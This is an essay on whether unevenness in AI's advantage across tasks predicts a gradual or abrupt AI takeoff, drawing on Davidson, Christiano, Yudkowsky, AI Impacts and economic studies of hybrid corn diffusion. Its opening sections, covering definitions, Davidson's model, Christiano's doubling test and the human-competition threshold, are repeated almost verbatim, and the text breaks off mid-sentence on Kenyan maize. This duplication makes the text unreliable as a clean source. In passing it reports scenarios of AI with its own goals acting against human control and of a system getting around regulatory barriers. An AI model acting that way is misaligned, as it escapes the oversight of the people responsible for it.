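# Does the unevenness of AI's advantage across tasks predict a gradual or an abrupt takeoff?

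## Why unevenness might set the pace of takeoff

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it, or in which AI starts to sharply accelerate its own progress. A gradual takeoff would last many years and pass through stages that people could see and respond to, while an abrupt one would take months or a few years. The research group AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), quotes a much wider scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

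One argument for a gradual takeoff starts from the unevenness of AI's abilities. A system may beat people by a wide margin at one task, roughly match them at another and fail at a third. If these margins differ a lot, a steadily improving AI overtakes people on one task after another over a long time, but if they are all about the same, it overtakes people on almost every task at once. Economists have reasoned this way about older technologies since the middle of the twentieth century, when Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn from region to region and Paul David asked why some farmers bought mechanical reapers years before others.

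Here, the incumbent is whatever did the work before, which for AI means human workers. A setting is a place, firm, country or task in which someone chooses between the incumbent and the new technology. Advantage is how much better or cheaper the new technology is than the incumbent in one setting, and spread is how much advantage varies across settings.

### Capability, adoption and AI research

AI's capabilities, the share of the economy's work it does, and how much it speeds up the development of better AI can each grow gradually or abruptly, and they need not grow at the same pace.

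Tom Davidson, who modeled takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures it by capability. His takeoff runs from the first AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone has deployed it. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates this "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's actual effect on some domain. Davidson guessed that capability would take about three years and deployment about ten, assuming that the AI does what its makers intend. He expects deployment to take longer because new technologies ordinarily take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organizations will resist replacement, and people will hesitate to hand decisions to machines. If the AI has goals of its own, he expects impact takeoff to be the faster of the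 two, with impact arriving suddenly once such systems act against human control.

Davidson expects hardly any gap between capability and use in AI research, because regulation is lighter there and laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems. His takeoff forecast depends on which tasks are counted. He gave a 50% chance of a takeoff in under three years when counting tasks across the whole economy, but about 30% when counting only tasks in AI research. The estimates differ because he expects AI to automate research early. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of the research, and progress would be faster.

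Much disagreement about dates comes from mixing these things up. In an example from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a computer scientist predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both could be right.

The best-known test of takeoff speed measures none of the three directly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the world economy's usual rate of roughly 3%. The test has some basis in history. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for doublings that were not preceded by one at least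 a quarter as fast. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a likely one in the preceding millennia, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are very sparse. Christiano gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

A takeoff can fail the test without any jump in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. The AI part can grow smoothly for years while remaining too small to notice. A reader's comment under that piece gives the arithmetic for the case where AI simply substitutes for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from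 200 to 400. In the four years before that, the total went from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in the human part is enough to make that a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5, and the total grew by little more than that in the preceding four years. This takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output still follows a smooth curve, only a steeper one.

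Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for abrupt takeoff, raises a different objection in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat exchange. He predicts that world output will stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. He argues that regulation and institutional reluctance will keep capable systems from speeding up growth until some system can get around them. If he is right, output is a poor measure of capability, and steady economic growth is not evidence of a gradual takeoff in the laboratories.

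### No single moment of overtaking

In February 2018 Katja Grace of AI Impacts began collecting the reasons people give for expecting a sudden jump near human-level AI. Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that it was disappointing how few minds the debate had changed. The collection became AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). One of its entries directly concerns unevenness.

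AI Impacts uses the term "human-competition threshold" for the argument that even perfectly steady progress in AI could produce a sudden jump in its value when it overtakes people. People currently do nearly all the work that takes intelligence, so an AI might be worth little while it is slightly worse than people and an enormous amount once it is slightly better. The argument doesn't require any particular level of intelligence to be special in nature.

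AI Impacts reply that no such moment exists. People differ in skill, so "competing with humans" already covers a range of levels. Competing with one person isn't a threshold either, because that person does many tasks and "the human-vs.-machine differential will vary by task". They allow one exception, where a rule or circumstance forces an employer to use either the person or the machine for everything. They judge the threshold argument weak, but say they would reconsider if humans turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters everywhere.

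They later tried to measure that range in years of AI progress. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). English draughts also took over 30 years, and StarCraft took about 20 to reach a high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020). Image recognition took only three years to get from untrained to trained human level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). I would not read any of these as forecasts for today's systems.

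## Why unevenness might set the pace of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it, or in which AI starts to accelerate its own progress sharply. A gradual takeoff would last many years and pass through stages that people could see and respond to. An abrupt one would take months or a few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by the research group AI Impacts in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), uses a much wider scale, on which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

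One argument for a gradual takeoff starts from the unevenness of AI's abilities. A system may beat people by a wide margin at one task, roughly match them at another and fail at a third. If these margins differ a lot, a steadily improving AI overtakes people on one task after another over a long time, but if they are all about the same, it overtakes people on almost every task at once. Economists have reasoned in a similar way about older technologies since the middle of the twentieth century, when Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn from region to region and Paul David asked why some farmers bought mechanical reapers before others.

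Here, the incumbent is whatever did the work before the new technology, which for AI means human workers. A setting is a place, firm, country or task in which someone chooses between the two. Advantage is how much better or cheaper the new technology is than the incumbent in one setting, and spread is how much advantage varies across settings.

### Capability, adoption and AI research

Takeoff can be gradual or abrupt in what AI systems can do, in how much of the economy's work they do, and in how much they speed up the development of better AI. These three can change at different rates.

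Tom Davidson, who modeled takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it by what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. His takeoff runs from the first AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates this "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's actual effect on some domain. Davidson guessed that capabilities takeoff would take about three years and deployment about ten, assuming that the AI does what its makers intend. He expects deployment to take longer because new technologies ordinarily take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organizations will resist replacement, and people will hesitate to hand decisions to machines. If the AI has goals of its own, he expects impact takeoff to be the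 faster of the two, with the impact arriving suddenly once such systems act against human control.

Davidson expects hardly any gap between what AI can do in AI research and what it is used for there, because regulation is lighter and the laboratories have good reason to use their own systems. He gave even odds to a takeoff of under three years when measuring it by tasks in the whole economy, but about 30% when measuring it by tasks in AI research alone. The estimates differ because he expects AI to automate research early. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, so progress would be faster.

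Some disagreement about dates comes from mixing these things up. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right, to take an example from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

The best-known test of takeoff speed measures none of the three directly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the world economy's usual rate of roughly 3%. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found an apparent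 case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one in the preceding millennia, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are very sparse. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives fast takeoff about one chance in three.

A takeoff can fail the test without any jump in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. The AI part can grow smoothly for years while remaining too small to notice. A reader's comment under the post works through the arithmetic when AI substitutes for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, the total went from about 101 to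 200, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5. AI added no more than that to the total in the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew just as smoothly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for abrupt takeoff, raises a different objection, which is that economic output is a poor measure of AI capability. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat exchange, he predicts that world output will stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He argues that regulation and institutional reluctance will keep capable systems from affecting growth statistics until some system can get around these barriers. On this view, steady economic growth is not evidence of a gradual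 takeoff in the laboratories.

### No single moment of overtaking

In February 2018, Katja Grace of AI Impacts began collecting the reasons people give for expecting a sudden jump near human-level AI. Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the wider debate had changed disappointingly few minds. One entry in the collection, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), is directly relevant to unevenness.

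AI Impacts argues that steady progress in AI could produce a sudden jump in its value when it overtakes humans, a point it calls the human-competition threshold. Humans dominate the world, so an AI not quite competitive with them might be worth little, while one slightly better than them might be worth an enormous amount. The argument doesn't require any particular level of intelligence to be special in nature.

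AI Impacts reply that no such moment exists. People differ in skill, so "competing with humans" already covers a range of levels. Competing with one particular person is also unlikely to work as a threshold, because "the human-vs.-machine differential will vary by task". They allow for an exception where something forces an employer to hire either the person or the machine. They judge the threshold argument weak, but say they would reconsider if humans turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters everywhere.

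AI Impacts tried to measure the range of human performance in years of AI progress. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. English draughts also took over 30 years, and StarCraft took about 20 to reach a high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020). In image recognition, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the passage from untrained to trained human level at only three years. These figures are not forecasts for current systems, because each is the width of a human range divided by the pace of progress at the time, and that pace has changed.

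The reply also does not rule out an abrupt takeoff. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a jump well above the past trend, measured in years of earlier progress. A takeoff that ran through every task in eighteen months without such a jump would be consistent with the reply and still be abrupt. Even with continuous progress, Davidson gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year.

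Yudkowsky would dispute AI Impacts' reliance on differences between tasks. He argues in Yudkowsky and Christiano that a small change in design separates humans from chimpanzees, and that it opened up many domains at once, from chipping handaxes to nuclear engineering. If AI research finds something equally general, the differences between tasks could shrink or stop mattering in a single step. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do optimize for it, which should make AI progress smoother. They disagree partly about whether unevenness across tasks is a lasting feature of AI or only a feature of the systems built so far.

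### The threshold model of diffusion

Economists who study diffusion, the way a technology spreads through a population of users, have a model that quantifies the reply. Credit for it goes largely to the economic historian Paul David, who recounts its origins in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David 2003). In a 1966 paper he studied the horse-drawn reaper, a machine that saved harvest labor but cost the same for a large farm as for a small one. It paid only above a certain acreage of grain, so large farms bought first. Others followed as changes in the relative cost of labor and machinery, along with Cyrus McCormick's design improvements, lowered the break-even acreage. David generalized the idea in 1969. In the model, every farmer knows about the reaper and chooses correctly, but adoption still takes years because farms differ.

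David points out that if all firms were identical, they would all choose the same adoption date, and only the speed of installation would spread adoption over time.

A simple version uses the bell curve. Write the new technology's advantage in setting *i* at time *t* as

m(t) + s·eᵢ

where m(t) is the average advantage, s is the spread, and eᵢ is a number drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that records how favorable setting *i* is. Let c be the switching cost, meaning whatever adoption costs beyond the price of the technology, such as retraining or scrapped equipment. A user switches when m(t) + s·eᵢ exceeds c, or in other words when eᵢ exceeds (c − m(t))/s. The share of settings that meet this condition is

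Φ((m(t) − c)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. When average advantage equals the switching cost, half the settings have switched.

The share is 10% when (m(t) − c)/s equals −1.28, and 90% when it equals +1.28. Average advantage therefore has to grow by 2.56 times s in between. If it grows at a constant speed v per year, the time from 10% to 90% adoption is

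2.56 · s / v.

With s = 1 and v = 0.25, average advantage takes four years to grow by one standard deviation, and the passage from 10% to 90% takes about 10 years. If either s is cut to 0.25 or v is raised to 1, the passage takes about 2.6 years.

David's version uses a log-logistic distribution instead of a normal one, and its break-even point falls by a constant percentage each year. This produces the logistic curve, the S shape familiar from adoption charts. The curve's steepness is γλ, where λ is the rate at which the break-even point falls and γ is larger when users are more alike. In terms of the standard deviation s, the formula becomes about 2.42·s/λ. The choice of curve hardly affects the middle of the process, but it would affect the last few percent of holdouts.

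### Spread divided by speed

How long a takeoff lasts depends on the spread of AI's advantage across tasks divided by the speed at which the break-even point falls. David notes that his simulated curves would be the same if the break-even point fell half as fast through a population half as spread out. A finding that AI is extremely jagged, with abilities far out of line with the human pattern, measures only the spread, so it can't by itself predict whether takeoff will be gradual or abrupt.

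In Davidson's model, how long it takes to close the gap between easier and harder tasks depends heavily on how fast effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows. His best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times more effective compute to train than AI able to do 20% of them. He argues that the gap could be large because AI may have strong comparative advantages at some tasks over others, and he points to language benchmarks whose estimated training requirements differ by a factor of around 10,000. He also expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A gap of 10,000 takes a little under six years to close at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

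A wide spread also makes adoption start earlier. Suppose the average advantage starts three units below the switching cost in each of the following cases.

| Spread s | Speed v per year | 10% adopted | 50% adopted | 90% adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | year 6.9 | year 12 | year 17.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | year 10.7 | year 12 | year 13.3 |
| 1 | 1 | year 1.7 | year 3 | year 4.3 |

Narrowing the spread leaves the midpoint at year 12 and moves the start and end of the transition closer to it. Five years before the midpoint, about one setting in ten has already switched with the wide spread, and practically none with the narrow one. Raising the speed makes everything happen earlier, including the first signs. Either change can produce a 2.6-year transition, but someone living through it would see a long quiet period before the rush if the spread were narrow, and hardly any quiet period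 if the speed were high.

The speed v need not stay constant either, because AI can speed up AI research. If v quadruples from 0.25 to 1 when adoption reaches 50%, going from 10% to 50% takes about five years and going from 50% to 90% takes a little over one. Extrapolating from the early years would then wrongly predict a gradual finish. The effect is milder in Davidson's simulations, where AI's contribution to research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

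Other models besides the threshold model produce S-shaped curves, so the curve alone is not evidence for it. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes the main rival, the epidemic model, in which people adopt late because they lack information about the technology. Users tell non-users about it, and adoption grows in proportion to the number of encounters between them, which again produces a logistic curve. David calls most of these explanations observationally equivalent at the level of aggregate data, so predicting duration from spread requires measuring the spread itself.

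Imitation can reverse the effect of spread. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains that small changes in how these thresholds vary can tip the outcome from almost no adoption to full adoption. In a simulation of 1,000 firms in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), widening the variation in thresholds without changing the average raised the chance of an adoption cascade from 0.20 to 0.99, because more firms were willing to go first. A modest cut in the average threshold raised it only to 0.36. The firms are simulated, and their network was chosen to be near a tipping point, so the numbers don't transfer to AI. But where firms decide mostly by watching each other, a wide spread may set off an abrupt takeoff.

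### Which differences count

An AI's advantage can vary across tasks, as when it writes good code but reads charts badly, and across users and places, as when the same system is worth more to a firm with orderly records than to one with paper files. Both count as spread in the model because they persist in a given setting until someone improves the technology or changes the setting. If the two spreads are independent, the square of the overall spread is the sum of their squares, so a spread of 0.8 across tasks and 0.6 across users gives an overall spread of 1. Removing every difference between users would reduce it only to 0.8, which at v = 0.25 would shorten the transition from about 10 years to about 8.

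Differences between tasks have their full effect on the pace of takeoff only if employers can hand over tasks one at a time. AI Impacts allowed for cases where they can't, and this exception could be large. Davidson observes that partly automating a job is hard, because its tasks depend on one another and firms have arranged everything around one person with the full context. Reorganizing normally takes decades. Suppose an employer must hand over a whole job of sixteen equally important tasks or none of it, and the AI's advantages on those tasks are independent. If adoption depends on the AI's average advantage across the sixteen, the spread between jobs is only a quarter of the spread between tasks, and a transition that would take 10 years task by task takes 2.6 years. If adoption depends on the AI's weakest task, it doesn't reach 10% until more than four years after the average task has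 crossed over, and then takes another five or six years to reach 90%.

Results can also vary across repeated tries at one task, which is different from spread across tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. A score of 50% could come from a system that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, or from one that succeeds half the time on every task. Users can adopt the first system straight away for the tasks it does well and wait for the rest. The second system is equally reliable on every task, so all the tasks switch to AI together. If users can easily recognize a correct answer, that system may be worth using everywhere, because four independent tries yield at least one success about 94% of the time. If checking an answer takes as much work as doing the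 task, it may be worth using nowhere.

This kind of unreliability lowers AI's average advantage or adds to the cost of switching to it. It makes the advantage uneven across tasks only when failure does more harm in some settings than in others, as an error in a drug dose does compared with one in a draft email.

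## Hybrid corn in the United States

Until the 1930s, American farmers grew open-pollinated corn. The wind carried pollen from plant to plant, and farmers saved kernels from their best ears to plant the next spring. To make hybrid seed, breeders fertilize corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years, which produces feeble "inbred lines", and then cross two unrelated lines. The offspring are vigorous again, and some yield more than the original varieties. Because inbred plants bear so little seed, these crosses were too expensive to sell. Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station solved this problem in 1918 by suggesting that two of the crosses be crossed with each other. Seed saved from a hybrid field yields much less, so farmers who switched had to buy new seed every year.

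No single hybrid suited the whole country. The length of the growing season depends largely on latitude, so a hybrid bred for Iowa was more likely to do well in Ohio than in Alabama. Breeders in the Southeast also had more trouble with insects and disease. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) called the hybrid "an invention of a method of inventing", because breeders had to repeat the work for each area. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but much of the South only in the mid-1940s. There would be no such delay for a single AI model released everywhere at once.

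### Origins, slopes and ceilings

Griliches had yearly figures for the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and in 132 of the smaller areas that the Department of Agriculture calls crop reporting districts. To each series he fitted a logistic curve,

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where P is the percentage planted with hybrids at time t, K is the ceiling (the level at which it settles), b is the slope, and a places the curve in time. As the origin, meaning the date when good hybrids became commercially available, he took the year in which an area reached 10% of its ceiling. With a slope of 1, adoption goes from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years. With a slope of 0.5 it takes eight.

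| State | Origin | Slope | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

The curves fit very closely, though the statisticians may have slightly improved the fit. Their instructions amounted to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." Griliches read the correspondence and concluded that this had not mattered much.

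Griliches explained when hybrids reached each market by the profit seed companies could expect from entering it. Jones had worked in Connecticut, but the hybrid business took off in the Corn Belt, where farmers planted the most corn and salesmen could visit them one by one. In the South, where corn plots were small and farms isolated, companies sold through stores. Griliches measured a market by its density, roughly the share of farmland planted with corn. Denser markets got hybrids earlier, but the correlation was only −0.44 across states and −0.55 across districts. It strengthened to −0.82 when he pooled all the districts that started in the same year. Since the start year is what he was trying to explain, pooling by it averages away much of the variation that weakens the correlation. I would put more weight on the −0.69 he got by pooling districts according to one seed company's climate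 zones.

He explained the slopes and ceilings by the farmers' profit from hybrids. Breeders believed that hybrids added about 15 to 20% to yields nearly everywhere. At 20%, land that gave 50 bushels an acre would gain ten, while land that gave 15 would gain only three. A farmer with more acres of corn also gained more in total. Among states, yield before hybrids and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in slopes and about 70% of the variation in ceilings. Among districts, they accounted for only 39% of the variation in ceilings, even with a measure of capital per farm added.

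*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains why a bigger profit should make farmers switch faster, and not just sooner. It compares farmers to statisticians who keep sampling until they are sure that two averages differ. The statisticians need fewer samples when the difference is large, and more when the results vary a lot. In the standard version of this problem, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. A farmer in a poor corn area might therefore need many more harvests to be convinced of a small but real gain.

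### Average advantage and spread

In the threshold model, a larger average advantage brings adoption forward without making the curve steeper, but Griliches found steeper curves where the average advantage was larger. His study is good evidence that a larger advantage means faster adoption, but much weaker evidence that a wider spread means slower replacement, because he had no measure of how profits differed from farm to farm. Alabama's adoption curve was half as steep as Iowa's. In the threshold model, this could mean that Alabama's farms varied twice as much, or that the advantage of hybrids grew half as fast there.

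He tested something close to the threshold model on data from Kansas. He assumed that everyone who would profit from hybrids planted them, and that profits followed a bell-shaped distribution around the district average. The percentage planted should then have risen and fallen with average profit, but it hardly did. A simple time trend accounted for about 90% of the variation, and profit added another 1 to 4%. He called the results "uniformly dismal", but he didn't think they refuted the idea that farmers use hybrids when it pays. He blamed his stand-in for expected profit, which was the actual profit of the previous year or two. He suggested that farmers' beliefs about hybrids changed steadily over time even when the real profit didn't, which sounds more like learning than a falling threshold.

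Griliches noticed that states had lower slopes than the districts inside them, because a state's curve adds up districts that started at different times. In Illinois, the nine listed districts reached their origins between 1935 and 1939, and their slopes averaged about 1.0, which corresponds to 4.4 years from 10% to 90%. The state as a whole took 5.6 years. The effect was much larger nationally. Alabama reached its origin twelve years after Iowa, a gap nearly three times as long as Iowa's own transition. Unevenness lengthened the transition, but much of it came from when seed companies and experiment stations got around to each area. Once good seed was on sale, individual districts in the Corn Belt changed over quickly.

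The ceilings have more to do with differences among farmers. Griliches argued that where the average profit is high enough, even the least suitable farm gains from switching, and the old seed disappears. Where it is low, some farms would lose money on hybrids and have no reason to switch. By 1959 adoption in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had settled at about 30 to 60%, because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land. In the threshold model, a ceiling of 30% means that the average advantage stopped growing about half a standard deviation below the switching cost, and a ceiling of 60% means that it stopped about a quarter of a standard deviation above it. So a wide spread can keep the old technology in use indefinitely, but only if the average stops improving near the break-even point. Iowa's farms may have differed from one another just as much,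 but if so, the average gain there was large enough to make switching worthwhile for all of them.

Ceilings are hard to estimate while adoption is still going on, and Griliches chose his by eye, picking whichever value made the curve look straightest on special graph paper. The choice also affects the slopes. If Alabama's true ceiling was 100% rather than 80%, its slope over the same years falls from 0.51 to about 0.39. Dixon's *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980) reassessed how much profitability explained, using later data, better estimating techniques and other measures of the speed of diffusion. Griliches published a response (AcaWiki, *Hybrid corn*). He had already conceded in 1960 that a ceiling was not "unique or constant" and would shift with better hybrids or a better market for corn. If so, the 1950s ceilings overstate how many farmers would never switch, because some were only late.

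### How large was the advantage before the droughts?

The economic historian Richard Sutch disputes the starting point of this account. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008), he argues that hybrids were not clearly worth buying when Iowa's farmers began to adopt them. He cites field trials in which a volunteer in each of twelve Iowa districts grew hybrid and open-pollinated corn in adjacent fields. From 1926 to 1933 the hybrids yielded 9.3% more on average, well short of 15 to 20%.

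For a typical Iowa farmer this meant less than four extra bushels an acre, and for a very good one perhaps six. Hybrid seed cost about $6 a bushel, enough for two acres, or $3 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so the seed had to produce about nine extra bushels an acre to pay for itself. Sutch leaves out what the farmer would have spent on ordinary seed. Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, put the price of hybrid seed in the late 1930s at about three and a half times that of open-pollinated seed. If we subtract the cost of ordinary seed at that ratio, the break-even gain falls to a little under seven bushels, still more than even a very good farmer was likely to get. The price of corn matters more. At the 80 cents it had fetched in the late 1920s, four bushels would have covered the full $3. I read Sutch as showing only that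 hybrids were a bad buy at the bottom of the Depression, not that they had no real advantage.

Griliches had rejected trial data of this kind because yields on Iowa's test plots were about twice those on ordinary farms, and he couldn't tell how the two were related. Sutch answers that his argument depends only on the percentage advantage, and that if the trials exaggerated the gain in bushels, the case for adopting early was even weaker than he claims.

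Sutch gives much of the credit for farmers buying the seed anyway to Henry A. Wallace, who founded the leading hybrid seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, and became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. The company would give a farmer enough free seed for half his land and take half of the extra crop as payment, so the farmer risked very little. In 1936 Wallace's department devoted its yearbook to plant and animal breeding. Congressmen handed out the yearbook to farmers, and a headline in it promised yield gains of up to 35%.

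Hybrids held up better in the droughts of 1934 and 1936, so their relative advantage was greatest when the harvest was worst. In the 1936 trials it ranged from 7% in one district to 54% in another, and averaged about 31% across the ten districts that got a usable result. The following year the hybrid share of corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois. Griliches's smooth fitted curves imply rises of about 17 and 12 points, so something seems to have sped up adoption. Sutch admits he can't separate the effect of the drought from that of the yearbook, since both came in 1936.

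Meyers and Rhode criticize both accounts. Griliches ignored the weather and assumed that seed prices were much the same everywhere, although the price of hybrid seed relative to ordinary seed varied noticeably between states and fell by about half between the late 1930s and the mid-1950s. Sutch took the high price as given, although the companies set it according to market conditions. The two accounts also describe different years. Griliches estimated returns of 300 to 1,000% on the extra cost of seed, but he used Kansas data that begin in 1940, by which time hybrids had improved. In Iowa's trials, their advantage averaged 16.1% from 1937 to 1939.

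These trials also allow a rough test of whether spread divided by speed sets the length of a transition. The hybrid advantage had a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points in 1926–33, but that figure mixes lasting differences between districts with chance variation from season to season. Comparing each district's average over 1926–32 with its yearly swings suggests a standard deviation of only about 2 points for the lasting differences and about 5 for the swings. The average advantage rose by about 0.8 points a year between the two periods. With the lasting differences as the spread s and this rise as the speed v, the formula 2.56 · s / v gives a transition of about seven years, compared with the four it took in Iowa. Using 5.9 as the spread would have given nineteen.

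I wouldn't put much weight on the estimate of seven. The trials had one volunteer per district, so they miss differences between neighboring farms, which would lengthen the estimate. They also leave out the recovery in corn prices and the free-seed offers, which would shorten it. But the gap between seven and nineteen shows the risk of measuring spread with a pooled standard deviation, which mixes year-to-year noise with unevenness. The two have different effects because a farmer can't choose to plant hybrid corn only in the good years.

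### Differences, contagion and learning

Hybrids could also have spread by contagion, as in the epidemic model, or by social learning, in which farmers wait until they have seen enough of their neighbors' harvests to believe that hybrids are profitable. Either process can produce an S-shaped curve even if all farmers are identical, in which case the length of the transition would not measure how uneven the advantage was.

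The best evidence about individual farmers comes from the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's study of how hybrid seed spread through two Iowa communities. According to Meyers and Rhode's summary, the study found that younger and better-educated farmers switched sooner and that drought played a part in early adoption. Ryan's figures, which Griliches reproduced, also show that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrids the first time he tried them. A farmer who already knew that hybrids would pay on his land had little reason to keep planting other seed in most of his fields, so these farmers seem to have been testing hybrids for themselves.

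The economist H. Peyton Young used the Ryan and Gross data in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009) to show that the exact shape of the adoption curve can help distinguish between the explanations. The relevant ratio is the fraction of remaining non-users who switch in a given year, divided by the fraction of all farmers who have already switched. Under contagion, each non-user's chance of switching is proportional to the number of users around him, so the ratio stays constant. If some farmers are easier to persuade, they switch first and the ratio falls, but it can't rise. For example, if 2% of farmers use hybrids and 2% of the rest switch that year, contagion implies that when 10% use them, no more than about 10% of the rest will switch. Under social learning, the ratio can rise for a while because evidence from past harvests accumulates and new users add to it. Young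 found that early adoption in the Iowa communities accelerated too sharply for contagion and fitted learning better, with farmers differing in how much evidence they needed.

For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, this ratio is the slope b, so fitting a logistic assumes that the ratio never changes. Griliches also excluded every observation below 5% of the ceiling, because small percentages are unreliable, but an early acceleration would show up in those observations. His excellent fits therefore can't settle whether there was one. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage was 0.7% in 1933, 6% in 1935 and 90% in 1940, which gives a ratio of about 1.1 for the first two years and 1.0 for the next five. I see no acceleration in these figures, but three points are very few, and acreage mixes farmers trying hybrids for the first time with farmers planting more of them.

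Two further problems make it hard to infer causes from the adoption curve. The 1934 drought could have caused an early acceleration without any learning from neighbors, by suddenly making hybrids more attractive to everyone. The threshold model can also reproduce almost any rising curve if the modeler can freely choose the distribution of farmers' thresholds. The curve's shape can be evidence against contagion, but it can't show that differences in advantage made adoption gradual.

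### Hybrid maize in Kenya

Tavneet Suri estimated the differences among Kenyan farmers directly in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2011). Hybrid maize greatly raises average yields in Kenya, and farmers had known about it for decades, yet many didn't plant it. Slow learning explains this poorly, particularly since some farmers kept switching to hybrids and back.

Suri used surveys that followed the same households from 1997 to 2004. Better farmers may be more likely to use hybrids, which would make it misleading to compare the yields of users and non-users in a single year. The surveys instead allow a comparison of the same farmer's harvests with and without hybrid seed, but only for farmers who switched. Many never did, so Suri had to estimate their gains with a model. She assumed that a farmer's gain from hybrids changes linearly with a trait that also affects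 yields from traditional seed. She estimated this relationship by comparing households with different histories of hybrid use, then used it to calculate the gain for every farmer.

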